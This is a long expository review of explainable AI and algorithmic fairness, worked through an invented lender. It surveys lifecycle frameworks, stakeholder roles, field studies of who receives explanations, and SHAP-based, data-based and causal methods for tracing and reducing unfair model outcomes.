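Deck and colleagues state that their goals overlap and do not form a complete list. Long-term fairness, for instance, partly consists of formal fairness measured repeatedly. They left out procedural fairness because its meaning differs between disciplines and sometimes within them. Whether the lender should use postcodes at all is a procedural question, so it comes up under two goals: fairness understanding, when managers consider which features are legitimate, and perceived fairness, when applicants give their views. The paper also leaves open whether privacy is part of data fairness.

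The map is not a process model, because it does not specify what the lender should do first, who must approve a result or when a goal has been met. It also assumes that the organisation wants to be fair, as acknowledged in the paper's example of COMPAS, the tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. The example describes what the developer could have done, so it cannot show that following the map leads to fairer systems.

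The paper treats stakeholder roles as beyond its scope, so it covers "when" more fully than "who". Some goals imply a recipient, such as the decision-maker for human oversight, but others do not. The lender can learn from the map that it should compare error rates during evaluation, but not whether an outside auditor should also see them or who should act if the developers ignore them.

### Other frameworks across the lifecycle

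To check whether an organisation has met its fairness goals, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) adapt the *assurance case* in *Fair by design*. An assurance case is a structured argument engineers use to show that a system is safe. It starts from a general claim, such as "this system is fair", divides it into more specific claims and supports each with evidence. Their example is a system that helps clinicians predict whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Meeting records could support the claim that a diverse team designed the system, and test results could support the claim that it meets a chosen statistical criterion.

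An explanation of the system's predictions is only one part of such an argument. The lender must also write down why its evidence supports its claim, so that others can challenge it. Kaas and colleagues also consider fairness to the clinicians, who might lose skills by relying on the system. A lender could consider the same risk for its loan officers. The paper shows how to construct the argument but does not test whether organisations that do so build fairer systems.

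*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) covers explanation itself in more detail. It divides explanation into six components: the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and the channel that communicates all this to people. For the channel, the paper proposes a language-model agent that would combine information from the other components and adapt it to each user's expertise.

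Their main addition is an explanation of the analysis set-up. Before training starts, users learn what the model will predict, how developers will measure its quality, and why they chose that measure. The lender would explain its definition of a default at this stage, because a later attribution will not show that the definition was a choice.

Fairness has a small place in this framework. The paper lists 112 questions that users might ask, and its overview includes one on fairness, "Is the model fair?", to be answered with fairness metrics. The framework also separately checks the data for under-represented groups. Paterakis and colleagues usefully point out that some methods for detecting outliers during data cleaning make bias worse. For example, a lender could delete the records of reliable payers in a small group because they look unusual. The framework sorts users into domain experts,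 data analysts and data scientists, all of whom work with the system, so the rejected applicant does not fit any category.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a record of a model for as long as it is in use, because people usually produce explanations one at a time, with methods that may contradict each other about the same model. The record stores the model's observed inputs and outputs and a set of readable rules that must reproduce every stored output. When a new case contradicts the rules, a documented procedure revises them. People get explanations by querying the record, so a developer, a loan officer and an auditor who ask about the lender's model in different years would all draw on the same source.

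Müller and colleagues tested the idea on a small neural network that sorts abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 4,177 observations, 187 of which had triggered an update, the record contained 20 rules. But rules that match every past output may still give the wrong reasons, because several sets of rules can fit the same decisions. A lender's record might list income as the reason when the model actually relies on postcode. To reduce this risk, they also store LIME attributions and require the rules to use the features that LIME marks as important, so the rules depend on LIME's accuracy.

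The record describes one fixed model, so a lender that retrains its model needs a new record. To keep a record, the lender must be able to log the model's behaviour and have the legal right to store applicants' data. Because the record starts with a trained model, it cannot help with problem formulation or data collection, where the lender makes many of the choices that affect fairness.

Explanations can also deteriorate after launch. *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to monitor the explanations along with the model. It recommends watching for shifts in the explanations, which may indicate that the model or its data have changed, and tracking cases where an explanation misled someone. For the lender, this would mean checking periodically that the reasons in its rejection letters still match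 what the model does.

Unlike the 2024 map, the ISO/IEC specification separates work on the explanation tool from what explanations contribute at each stage of development, evaluation and deployment. The lender's developers would thus have to test whether SHAP describes their model accurately before using it to look for unfairness. The specification also covers monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement. It sets out objectives for ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors and the people a system affects, and so gives more attention to the "who" that Deck and colleagues set aside.

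## Who are the stakeholders, and who gets explanations in practice?

A lender that should explain something during evaluation or use also has to decide who should receive the explanation. Researchers have grouped the possible recipients in several ways, for different purposes.

### Sorting people by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, wanted to help system owners and regulators see who needs what from a system and whose goals clash. They define six roles by a person's relation to the system. One of their scenarios is a loan application, so the roles fit the invented lender closely:

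| Role | At the lender | What they want to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creators | Developers, and the company that owns the system | How to improve the system |
| Operators | Staff who enter applications and see the scores | Whether they are giving the model the right inputs |
| Executors | Senior staff who set the rule for approving loans | How to make good decisions with the scores |
| Decision-subjects | Applicants | Why they got this result, and how to challenge or change it |
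| Data-subjects | Past borrowers whose records trained the model | How the lender uses their data |
| Examiners | Staff of a regulator or ombudsman | Whether the system and its past decisions followed the rules |

Executors, unlike operators, have discretion over decisions. In the loan scenario, the employee who talks to applicants is an operator because senior staff have already decided how scores turn into decisions. She makes no lending decisions herself, so a better explanation cannot help her make them more fairly.

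Most classifications leave out data-subjects. Someone who repaid a loan years ago may object to the lender using her record to judge other people. She never sees a score, so an explanation of one would not help her. She needs to know what data went into the model and what would happen if she asked the lender to delete hers. If the model is a neural network, for example, deleting her data would not change its behavior until the lender retrained it.

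Langer and colleagues divide stakeholders into five groups: developers, deployers, users, regulators and affected people. Because deployers are a separate group, the lender counts as a stakeholder with its own interests even if it bought the model from another company and its loan officers are the ones who use it.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, sorts people by why they want an explanation into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. At an insurance company, the paper's "users" include the director, the staff who price policies with an AI tool, and the clients. All of them may need an explanation to decide what to do, but grouping the insurer with its clients hides any dispute between them over the price.

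*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers the most practical scheme for choosing an explanation method. Designers decide who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. The scheme divides the people who may need one into four groups by their goals and knowledge. Developers know a lot about the technology and little about the field of use, while the reverse is true of operators, such as bankers and doctors. Validators, such as auditors, know a moderate amount about both, and subjects, such as patients and customers, know little about either.

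The paper then recommends feature attribution mainly for developers and validators, and counterfactual explanations for operators, validators and subjects. Methods that trace a model's internal circuits suit only developers. These matches are based on the literature and the paper's account of designers' needs, so a lender would still have to test them on its own staff and applicants.

### One person with two roles

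Suppose a loan officer decides borderline applications and also reviews complaints from rejected applicants. To decide an application, she needs a quick account of that case, such as the evidence for and against approval. To review a complaint, she needs the explanation as it stood on the day of the decision and a comparison with similar applicants.

If the lender classes her as an operator and gives her only the first kind of explanation, she cannot do her Friday job properly. If a complaint is about one of her own rejections, she has a personal interest in finding the rejection justified, so the lender should give that case to someone else.

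People often hold more than one role. Preece and colleagues mention a criminologist who builds a predictive tool, uses it for research and worries about its effects on society. Roles can also change over time. Tomsett and colleagues describe a bail scenario in which a defendant's lawyers become examiners when the defendant appeals. In both papers, one person can hold several roles, but a designer can still wrongly assume that each role has a fixed set of needs.

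*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes what people know separately from what they want to do. It divides knowledge into three kinds: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the wider social setting, or the field that the data come from.

Dhar and colleagues rate subjects as low in knowledge of the field, which may be true of credit scoring in general. But a rejected applicant knows her own working life better than the lender does. If the lender showed her its record of her employment, she could spot the error with temporary contracts at once, without SHAP values or an investigation.

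Suresh and colleagues also separate long-term goals, such as understanding a model, from seven shorter-term objectives and the tasks that serve them. One task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discriminatory behaviour can help a developer repair a model, an auditor check compliance and an applicant contest a rejection. Lawyers and activists may also want to contest decisions, although a role-based scheme would probably list this need only under affected people.

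They checked the scheme against 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them. This does not show that designers who use it produce better explanations. A lender still needs roles to assign responsibility for tasks such as answering complaints.

In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. They asked people what they wanted to know instead of inferring it from their position, and turned the answers into a "playbook" for developers. For each stakeholder group, the playbook lists the explanations people want, whom they need to be able to ask, and what an explainer should be careful about.

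All but two of the 18 participants had experience in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Many preferred to try a system on different cases or question its developers, and they asked about the data more often than about the model's inner workings. Some had to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else, such as a commander. All had postgraduate degrees, so their answers are a poor guide to what a rejected loan applicant would want.

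### Who received explanations before 2020

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence on who receives explanations in practice. It draws on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used explanations of individual decisions.

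Engineers and data scientists received most of these explanations and used them to check models before launch. Of the eight uses the paper summarises, five were for engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None were for the people the models made predictions about. Even the counterfactual explanations, which were for a model about access to Medicare (the US public health insurance programme), went to engineers.

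The interviews suggest several reasons. Explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, partly because the models had learned coincidental patterns, so organisations hesitated to show them to outsiders. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to generate, and some explanations risked exposing private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea of why they wanted explanations, and some executives came to treat them as a formality.

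These findings are now more than seven years old. Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average company.

In *Who needs to know what, when?*, Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021) looked at how the audience for explanations changes over a system's lifecycle. In August and September 2019, they interviewed 30 employees of one large technology and consulting company about projects that analysed text. While building a model, developers wanted to understand its inner workings to debug it.

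Clients became involved when the developers demonstrated a trial version. They wanted to know what data the model had learned from and whether it would work on their own data. One team began by showing clients diagrams and equations, then switched to examples after a few weeks. Once a system was in use, people mostly asked for an explanation when an output surprised them. Business users found a LIME chart confusing and asked for a short text instead.

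Clients also asked whether they could change the feature behind a prediction, because knowing about it was of little use if they couldn't. Responsibility for a model could also pass to people less prepared for it, as at one financial client, where IT staff with little experience of AI took over from data scientists. The study included no clients or end users, so it reports their needs only as the company's employees understood them.

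In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found that people's tasks and strategies differed between planning, building and deploying a model. They describe interpretability as something colleagues in different roles negotiate with one another.

### Newer field studies

Later studies cover more kinds of staff. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people who developed or used language models across ten private organisations. Besides engineers, the sample included lawyers, product managers, customer service staff and end users. When they discussed explainability and transparency, 53% mentioned the design decisions behind a model and 47% the reasons for an output. Only 2% mentioned fairness metrics, though some may have cared about fairness without regarding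 metrics as part of transparency.

Some of the people who needed information were developers' colleagues. Staff who tested the systems said they needed information about customers and end users to check for social biases, but had no way to get it. Several deployers did not know what harm a system might do, so they could not ask the right questions. One participant believed that making a system transparent would necessarily make its outputs fair.

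For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries about fairness. They did not mention fairness when recruiting, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. Eleven of the 26 used no specific technique to promote fairness. One computer vision engineer used LIME and SHAP to see which features influenced a model's decisions.

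Only three participants used explicit fairness metrics, while eleven relied on general performance measures such as accuracy. Sixteen left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against one another, and one called it "a cherry on top of the cake". Nine said that technical or domain experts interpreted fairness requirements in their projects. Others named managers or wider teams that included testers, designers and clients, but none of the categories covers the people a system affects. Some participants worked on wireless communication or optical detection, where fairness between groups of people may rarely be an issue, so the figures may overstate how much fairness is neglected in areas such as lending.

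For the most recent study, *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations. Even organisations that used personalised recommendations rarely prioritised explainability, because daily operations came first, though some had visual tools that helped engineers and newsrooms communicate. Banks could behave differently, because a wrongly rejected loan does far more harm than a bad news recommendation, and lenders may also have a legal duty to give reasons.

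None of these newer studies counted who receives explanations, so it is unclear whether engineers still get most of them. Researchers have also mostly consulted the people who build, sell or manage systems, and hardly ever the people affected by their decisions, such as rejected applicants or defendants.

### Where interests conflict

Organisations often explain their decisions because they want people to accept them. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a company that explains its decisions to rejected job applicants to show that it is fair and to gain their trust. In the interviews by Balayn and colleagues, product managers and designers wanted to disclose essential information to customers partly to win their support.

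A rejected applicant may want the explanation for the opposite reason, to find out whether she has grounds to object. One explanation can satisfy both her and the company if it treated her fairly, but if it did not, an explanation that helps her will leave the company with less trust than it hoped to gain.

The company can favour itself without lying, by choosing which true explanation to give. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who would have got the loan with either £4,000 more income or a different postcode. The income explanation sounds like prudent lending and gives her something to work towards, while the postcode explanation might lead her to suspect discrimination and complain. If the lender can choose freely, it has a reason to give only the income explanation. It could also go further and design explanations to mislead.

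In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2022), John-Mathews studied this incentive through a randomised experiment on the "denunciatory power" of explanations, meaning their capacity to make people denounce a decision as unfair. This power varied with the recipient's gender and education. John-Mathews concluded that providers who are free to choose explanations according to how people respond will tend to choose those with little denunciatory power. A lender should therefore be careful about treating few complaints as evidence of fairness, since its choice of explanation may have kept the number down.

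Stakeholders' interests also conflict over how much to reveal. An applicant wants to know how to improve her score, but the lender fears she will manipulate it. Developers may want to protect trade secrets. A data scientist in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study spoke of having to explain a model "without revealing too much" about how it worked.

The interests of affected people can also conflict. The lender could explain a rejection by showing the applicant the most similar past borrowers, but this might disclose those borrowers' debts to a stranger. A researcher whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed about a project analysing a workplace forum warned that explanations could reveal which employee had written something.

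Tomsett and colleagues suggest that owners plan for such conflicts by giving each role a different level of access. This can protect past borrowers' privacy, but it leaves the owner to settle disputes it has a stake in. Legal duties and outside auditors can limit the owner's discretion.

The interests sometimes coincide. When the lender corrects its employment records, reliable payers in group B get loans and the lender gains good customers. The interests are more likely to conflict when the fair decision costs the lender money or the explanation could support a legal claim.

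### Questions by stakeholder and stage

The following table combines the classifications above with the stages of the 2024 map, grouped into three periods, and applies them to the lender. No single source proposes this combination. Each cell gives a question and, in italics, an explanation in the broad sense that could answer it. The field studies mainly document the questions that developers and deployers ask, so the other rows rest more on argument than on observation. Someone with two roles needs the explanations from both rows.

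| Stakeholder | Before a model exists | While developers build and test it | Once it is in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | How did staff record applicants' employment? *Datasheet* | Which features lower the scores of reliable payers in group B? *Average SHAP values by group* | Has the model's behaviour changed since launch? *Regular reports on error rates and explanations* |
| Deployer (the lender's managers) | Whom would each fairness criterion help, and at what cost? *Base rates and results from trial models* | Does the model meet the objective we chose? *Model card with results by group* | Do complaints point to a common fault? *Summary of decisions, complaints and corrections* |
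| Decision-maker (loan officer) | What will the model predict, and what may I still decide? *Statement of the system's purpose and the officer's discretion* | For which applicants does the model often go wrong? *Examples of errors, with error rates* | How far should I rely on this score? *Similar past cases, uncertainty, and evidence for and against approval* |
| Affected person (applicant) | What will the lender judge me on? *Plain list of proposed features, with reasons* | Does the model wrongly reject people like me more often? *Error rates by group in plain language* | Why was I rejected, and what can I correct, contest or change? *Main reasons, the lender's data about her, a counterfactual explanation and a contact person* |
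| Past borrower whose data trained the model | What will the lender do with my record? *Notice of how it will use the data* | How much does my record influence the model? *Training data attribution* | What happens if I ask the lender to delete my record? *Statement of whether and when it will retrain the model* |
| Auditor | Why did the lender choose this fairness objective? *Record of the options and reasons* | Do the tests support the lender's claim of fairness? *Full test results and access to run new tests* | Why did the lender reject this applicant last year? *Stored inputs, decision and original explanation* |

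## How can developers use explanations to find unfairness?

The lender's developers know that their model approves 80% of the reliable payers in group A and 60% of those in group B. The rates show a problem but don't show why it occurs. The cause could be a misleading feature, faulty training records or a real difference in the groups' circumstances. Developers are well placed to investigate because they can inspect the data, query the model as often as they like and retrain it. Many of their methods build on the Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP.

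### How SHAP divides one score

SHAP treats the features as players and the applicant's score as the payout. Imagine revealing an applicant's features to the model one at a time, in random order. Before the model has any of them, its output is the average score. Each new feature moves the output up or down, and the feature's Shapley value is its average move over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

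Here n is the number of features, S ranges over every set of features without j, and v(S) is the model's average output when it has only the features in S. The last bracket is the change in that average when j is added to S, and the fraction is the share of all feature orders in which the features in S come first and j comes next.

Suppose a model uses only income and late payments. If adding income first lowers an applicant's score by 10 points and adding it second lowers the score by 14, income's Shapley value is the average, −12. With 20 features, there are more than a million possible combinations, so software usually estimates the values.

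In any order, the moves add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The averages of the moves must therefore add up to it too:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φₙ(x)

where f(x) is her score and φ₀ is the average score. This additive property lets developers use SHAP on groups as well as individuals.

### Dividing a gap between groups

Take the average of both sides of that equation over everyone in group A, then do the same for group B, and subtract. The average score φ₀ appears in both lines and cancels, which leaves

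mean_A(f) − mean_B(f) = Σⱼ [ mean_A(φⱼ) − mean_B(φⱼ) ]

The gap in mean score between two groups equals the sum of the gaps in mean attribution across all features. The SHAP software tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* uses this result to find which features drive a disparity. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2021) gives a short proof and notes that both groups need the same baseline φ₀. If developers compared each group with its own average, the gap would be in the baselines and the attributions would not show it.

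By the same arithmetic, the lender's job-history feature lowered the mean score of reliable payers by 7 points in group B and 1 point in group A, so it contributed 6 points to the gap between the two means.

### A proxy with all the weight

A small model shows how far such a result can differ from a check on the sensitive feature. Its score is 0.5 × income + 0.5 × postcode, with zero weight on group. Income runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to group or postcode, so its mean is the same in both groups. The postcode indicator is 1 for 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the groups are the same size.

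The gap in mean score is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30. If SHAP fills in missing features at random from the whole population, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model like this one is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Postcode then accounts for the whole gap, and the sensitive feature has zero importance.

Now the developers add 0.30 to the score of everyone in group B:

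| Mean attribution | Group A | Group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Original model* | | | |
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| *With 0.30 added for group B* | | | |
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Group | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second model closes the gap by relying heavily on group, the sensitive feature, whereas the original model has a gap without using group at all. Low importance for the sensitive feature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity. Deck and colleagues criticise papers that treat low importance as a guarantee of parity.

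Equal mean scores don't guarantee equal approval rates either. Suppose everyone has an income of 0.5. In the second model, 80% of group A score 0.75 and the rest 0.25, while 80% of group B score 0.55 and the rest 1.05. A cut-off of 0.6 approves 80% of A and 20% of B, and a cut-off of 0.5 approves 80% of A and all of B. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides the difference between the groups' whole score distributions among the features, instead of the difference between their means.

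The division also depends on how SHAP fills in the features that the model has not yet been given. Popoola and Sheppard define v(S) using only people who share the known features. If an applicant is known to belong to group A, SHAP then treats a postcode indicator of 1 as likely. This divides the original model's gap equally, 0.15 for postcode and 0.15 for group, even though the model gives group no weight. Both answers are correct Shapley values. The definition that draws on the whole population describes what the model uses, while the other also credits a feature for the information it carries about other features. Developers who don't know which definition their software uses can easily misread the result.

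### What the sum leaves undecided

The decomposition doesn't show whether the lender may legitimately use postcode. People in some districts may really be more likely to default because a large employer has closed there. Or past lenders may have avoided those districts, leaving residents little chance to build up a record of repaying. Postcode contributes 0.30 in both cases, so someone has to judge whether it is an acceptable basis for the decision.

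The SHAP tutorial demonstrates a related limit with 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Sex has no effect on whether they default, so any gap between men's and women's predicted risk must come from an error. When the simulation understates women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and the decomposition correctly attributes the gap to reported income. But it would attribute the gap to the same feature if women really earned less.

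Faulty outcomes are harder to trace than faulty features. Another version of the simulation records too few of women's defaults. No gap appears at first because none of the features is related to sex. Once the model also gets a shopping score that correlates with sex, it uses the score to reproduce the error, and the decomposition attributes the resulting gap to the score. The tutorial then suggests temporarily adding sex to the model. The share of the gap that came from faulty outcomes moves from the shopping score to sex, while a share that came from under-reported job history stays where it was. This works in a simulation with a few features and known errors, but a real lender would not know the right answer to compare the result with.

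The decomposition is most clearly useful when errors cancel out. When the simulated data record too few defaults and too short job histories for women, the model has no measurable gap overall, but the decomposition shows two large contributions in opposite directions. Women who do not shop at the store in question still get lower scores than they should.

Ferrara tests for such differences by training a second model to predict an applicant's group from their SHAP values alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even when their approval rates match. In the postcode example, the second model could predict the group correctly 80% of the time from the postcode attribution. This test detects proxies that looking only at the sensitive feature would miss, but it would also flag a difference in income that the lender considers legitimate.

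Developers sometimes can see a purchased model's decisions but cannot test it on altered inputs. For such cases, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring how much information a given feature and the decision share about the sensitive feature. A high value suggests that the given feature may be a proxy for the sensitive one, but does not prove that the model uses it.

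### Recent tests, and what outcome statistics already show

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply the Shapley rule directly to a fairness metric. They trained a model on US census records to predict who earns a high income, and divided the gap in true positive rates between men and women among four features. The contributions, where positive numbers widen the gap in favour of men, were:

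| Feature | Contribution | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 |
| Hours worked per week | 0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 |

The contributions add up to a gap of 0.48. The confidence intervals are a real improvement on a plain bar chart, since the data contained only 501 high-earning women against 2,862 high-earning men. But they cover only sampling error, and the results also depend on the rule for sharing credit. When Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried four other rules, the contribution of age ranged from 0.131 to 0.817. Developers can be fairly confident that age widened the gap, but less confident about how much.

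Comparing true positive rates would have revealed the same gap of 0.48 without attribution. In the postcode example, subtracting two mean scores also gives the gap, and a table of postcodes by group shows where to look. Attribution is most useful when a model has many interacting features or when the effects of features cancel out.

Average feature importance on its own can miss a gap that outcome statistics make obvious. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) present a tool that developers can run on a dataset before they build their own model. It examines a small neural network trained as a stand-in for that model. On census data, race had an average SHAP importance of only 0.010, against 0.891 for education, yet the ratio of favourable prediction rates between racial groups was 0.564, where 1 would be parity. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that other features acted as proxies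 for race. A feature's average importance can also look low because the feature matters only for a small group. The developers' final model might behave differently from the stand-in, so a result like this is best treated as an early warning.

Another of the tool's measures is less convincing. On a German credit dataset, it flagged all 200 test cases as individually discriminatory, although changing people's age and sex barely altered their predicted chances (on average, the lowest was 94% of the highest). The paper defines the measure as the entropy, or uncertainty, of a person's average prediction across these changes in age and sex, so it is high whenever the model is unsure about someone, even if age and sex have no effect.

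These tests show that the software can calculate informative numbers. But none of them compared developers who had explanations with developers who had only outcome statistics, so they don't show that explanations help developers repair more unfairness.

### Tracing unfair outputs to training records

Feature attributions cannot show why a model learned to rely on a feature. Practitioners told Boufaied and colleagues in interviews that fairness concerns often arise early, from unbalanced data and labelling problems, so it makes sense to look for the cause in the training records.

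Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, explain how Gopher, one of the tools that Baker and Xiang describe, does this. It measures the *responsibility* of a set of records S for a chosen kind of bias:

R(S) = (bias before − bias after removing S) / bias before

If the gap in approval rates were 20 percentage points and deleting a set reduced it to 9, the set's responsibility would be 55%.

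To reduce computation, Gopher considers only sets with short descriptions, such as "women aged 45 or over", and builds longer descriptions from promising shorter ones. It also estimates each set's effect instead of retraining the model. Adding up the effects of single records gives poor estimates for a group, because similar records can partly substitute for one another. Gopher therefore uses a more elaborate formula that accounts for this.

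A model trained on the German credit data favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training records, and removing them cut the bias by 55.2%, a figure Pradhan and colleagues confirmed by retraining the model. The records mostly labelled older people as good risks, which may be accurate. High responsibility for bias is a reason to inspect records, but deleting them just to improve the metric could discard true information.

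The census data contain a clearer fault. The income column reports household income for married people, and the dataset has more married men than married women, so the model learns to associate married men with high incomes. A SHAP chart might show that marital status and gender affect the predictions, but developers would need to examine the records to discover that married people's incomes are household incomes.

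Gopher worked less well for neural networks. On the census data, its estimates were far below the true effects, and the best set it found contained 7.89% of the records but removed only 12% of the bias. The lender could still use Gopher to find candidate sets, then check each one by retraining the model without it.

### What causal decomposition adds and assumes

Attribution methods list features side by side, although one feature may cause another. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes this as a weakness of Shapley-based methods and presents an alternative that divides a gap among causal paths. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of path. A *direct* effect runs straight from the sensitive feature to the outcome. An *indirect* effect passes through a *mediator*, which the sensitive feature influences. A *spurious* effect comes from a *confounder*, which is associated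 with both the sensitive feature and the outcome but isn't caused by the sensitive feature.

If landlords discriminate against group B, group membership affects where people live, so postcode is a mediator. If group B happens to be younger, and younger people have shorter credit histories, age is a confounder. The lender might see only the first case as its concern, but a SHAP chart would not distinguish between the two.

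Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, present software that calculates these effects from a dataset and has a language model write up the results. With x₀ and x₁ for the two groups, w for the mediators and z for the confounders, the direct effect on an outcome y is

DE = Σ_{z,w} [ P(y | x₁, z, w) − P(y | x₀, z, w) ] × P(w | x₀, z) × P(z)

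The software compares people from the two groups who have the same mediators and confounders, then averages the differences using mediator values typical of group x₀. To get the total causal effect, it holds only the confounders constant. The rest of the observed gap is spurious.

The formula gives the true effect only if the developers have drawn the causal graph correctly and measured every confounder. Two examples in the paper show how much the result depends on the graph. Both use census data in which women are more likely than men to have a low income. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, about 16 of the gap's 19 percentage points were a direct effect of gender. With family relationship and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators, 97% of a gap of about 17 points was spurious. The paper concludes from the second graph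 that there was no substantial discrimination.

That conclusion is doubtful. The relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", so it partly records gender. Almost no women have the value "husband", so the formula has hardly any women to compare with men in that category. It is also odd to treat being a husband as something that precedes gender. The reversal is a good reason to have several people draw the graph before anyone sees the results.

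More detailed questions need more assumptions. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that observed data alone are less likely to determine finer effects. Deck and colleagues also cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that things shown in a graph as effects of sex are part of what sex means socially. If the objection is right, the calculation can't change a person's sex while keeping everything else about her the same.

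Even a correct graph does not settle which paths are morally acceptable. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), people first decide which paths count as a business necessity, and fairness then requires the effect along every other path to be zero. The lender would have to decide whether the path through postcode counts as a business necessity.

### Using explanations to reduce unfairness

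Once developers suspect a feature, the simplest remedy is to drop it. In the original postcode model, dropping postcode removes the gap, but also any information postcode gives about repayment. After retraining, the model may give more weight to another proxy. In the second model, dropping the heavily used sensitive feature brings back the gap of 0.30.

The sign of a feature's effect in each group can help developers choose which feature's influence to reduce. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe a case in which income raises acceptance for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status instead raises men's acceptance and lowers women's, the overall gap looks the same, but reducing the feature's influence helps women.

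Developers can also change the training procedure. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, who worked at the credit bureau Experian, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × penalty

A simple linear model predicts the main model's scores from group membership alone, and the fairness penalty grows with the squares of the linear model's SHAP values for group membership. The developer sets a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on fairness. Hickey and colleagues report fairer models on synthetic, census and commercial credit data.

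Because the simple model has only one input with two possible values, its coefficient is the difference between the groups' mean scores. For the original postcode model the difference is 0.30, so the penalty detects the proxy. The developers could have penalised that difference directly, without using SHAP. The method is more useful if the simple model includes other features, as Hickey and colleagues suggest.

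*FairSHAP* (2025) changes the training data instead. It uses Shapley values to find the data points that contribute most to disparities and modifies only those. This limits the damage to the data, but the lender would then be training on altered records of real people, which is harder to justify than correcting an error.

Some remedies for unfairness work without explanations. When Amri-Jouidel and colleagues adjusted their model's decisions with a standard method for equalized odds, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.48 to 0.047 and was no longer statistically significant. They used Shapley values only to confirm that the features' contributions had also shrunk.

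### When ignoring the sensitive feature does harm

Many of these remedies are meant to make a model ignore the sensitive feature, which can backfire, as the college test scores showed. Researchers call the underlying problem *differential subgroup validity*, and the lender could face it too.

Suppose 400 applicants have been in their jobs for only a short time. Half of the 300 in group A would repay, as would 80 of the 100 in group B, where short contracts are normal even for people with steady work. A model that ignores group estimates the same 57.5% chance of repayment for everyone, because 230 of the 400 would repay. If the lender requires 70%, it rejects all of them, including the 80 in group B who would repay. A model that took group into account would approve group B's applicants.

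An attribution chart for the first model would look reassuring, since group has no influence and the feature applies equally to everyone. Outcome statistics would reveal the harm if the lender had repayment data for people it normally rejects. Deck and colleagues warn that removing group-specific patterns can favour patterns that hold for the majority. In their example, the language of hate speech varies with the group it targets, so a detector that accounts for this can be both more accurate and fairer.

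If the lender is not allowed to use group membership, it could look for a feature that explains the difference, such as uninterrupted work under several contracts.

### Finding the cause of a change after release

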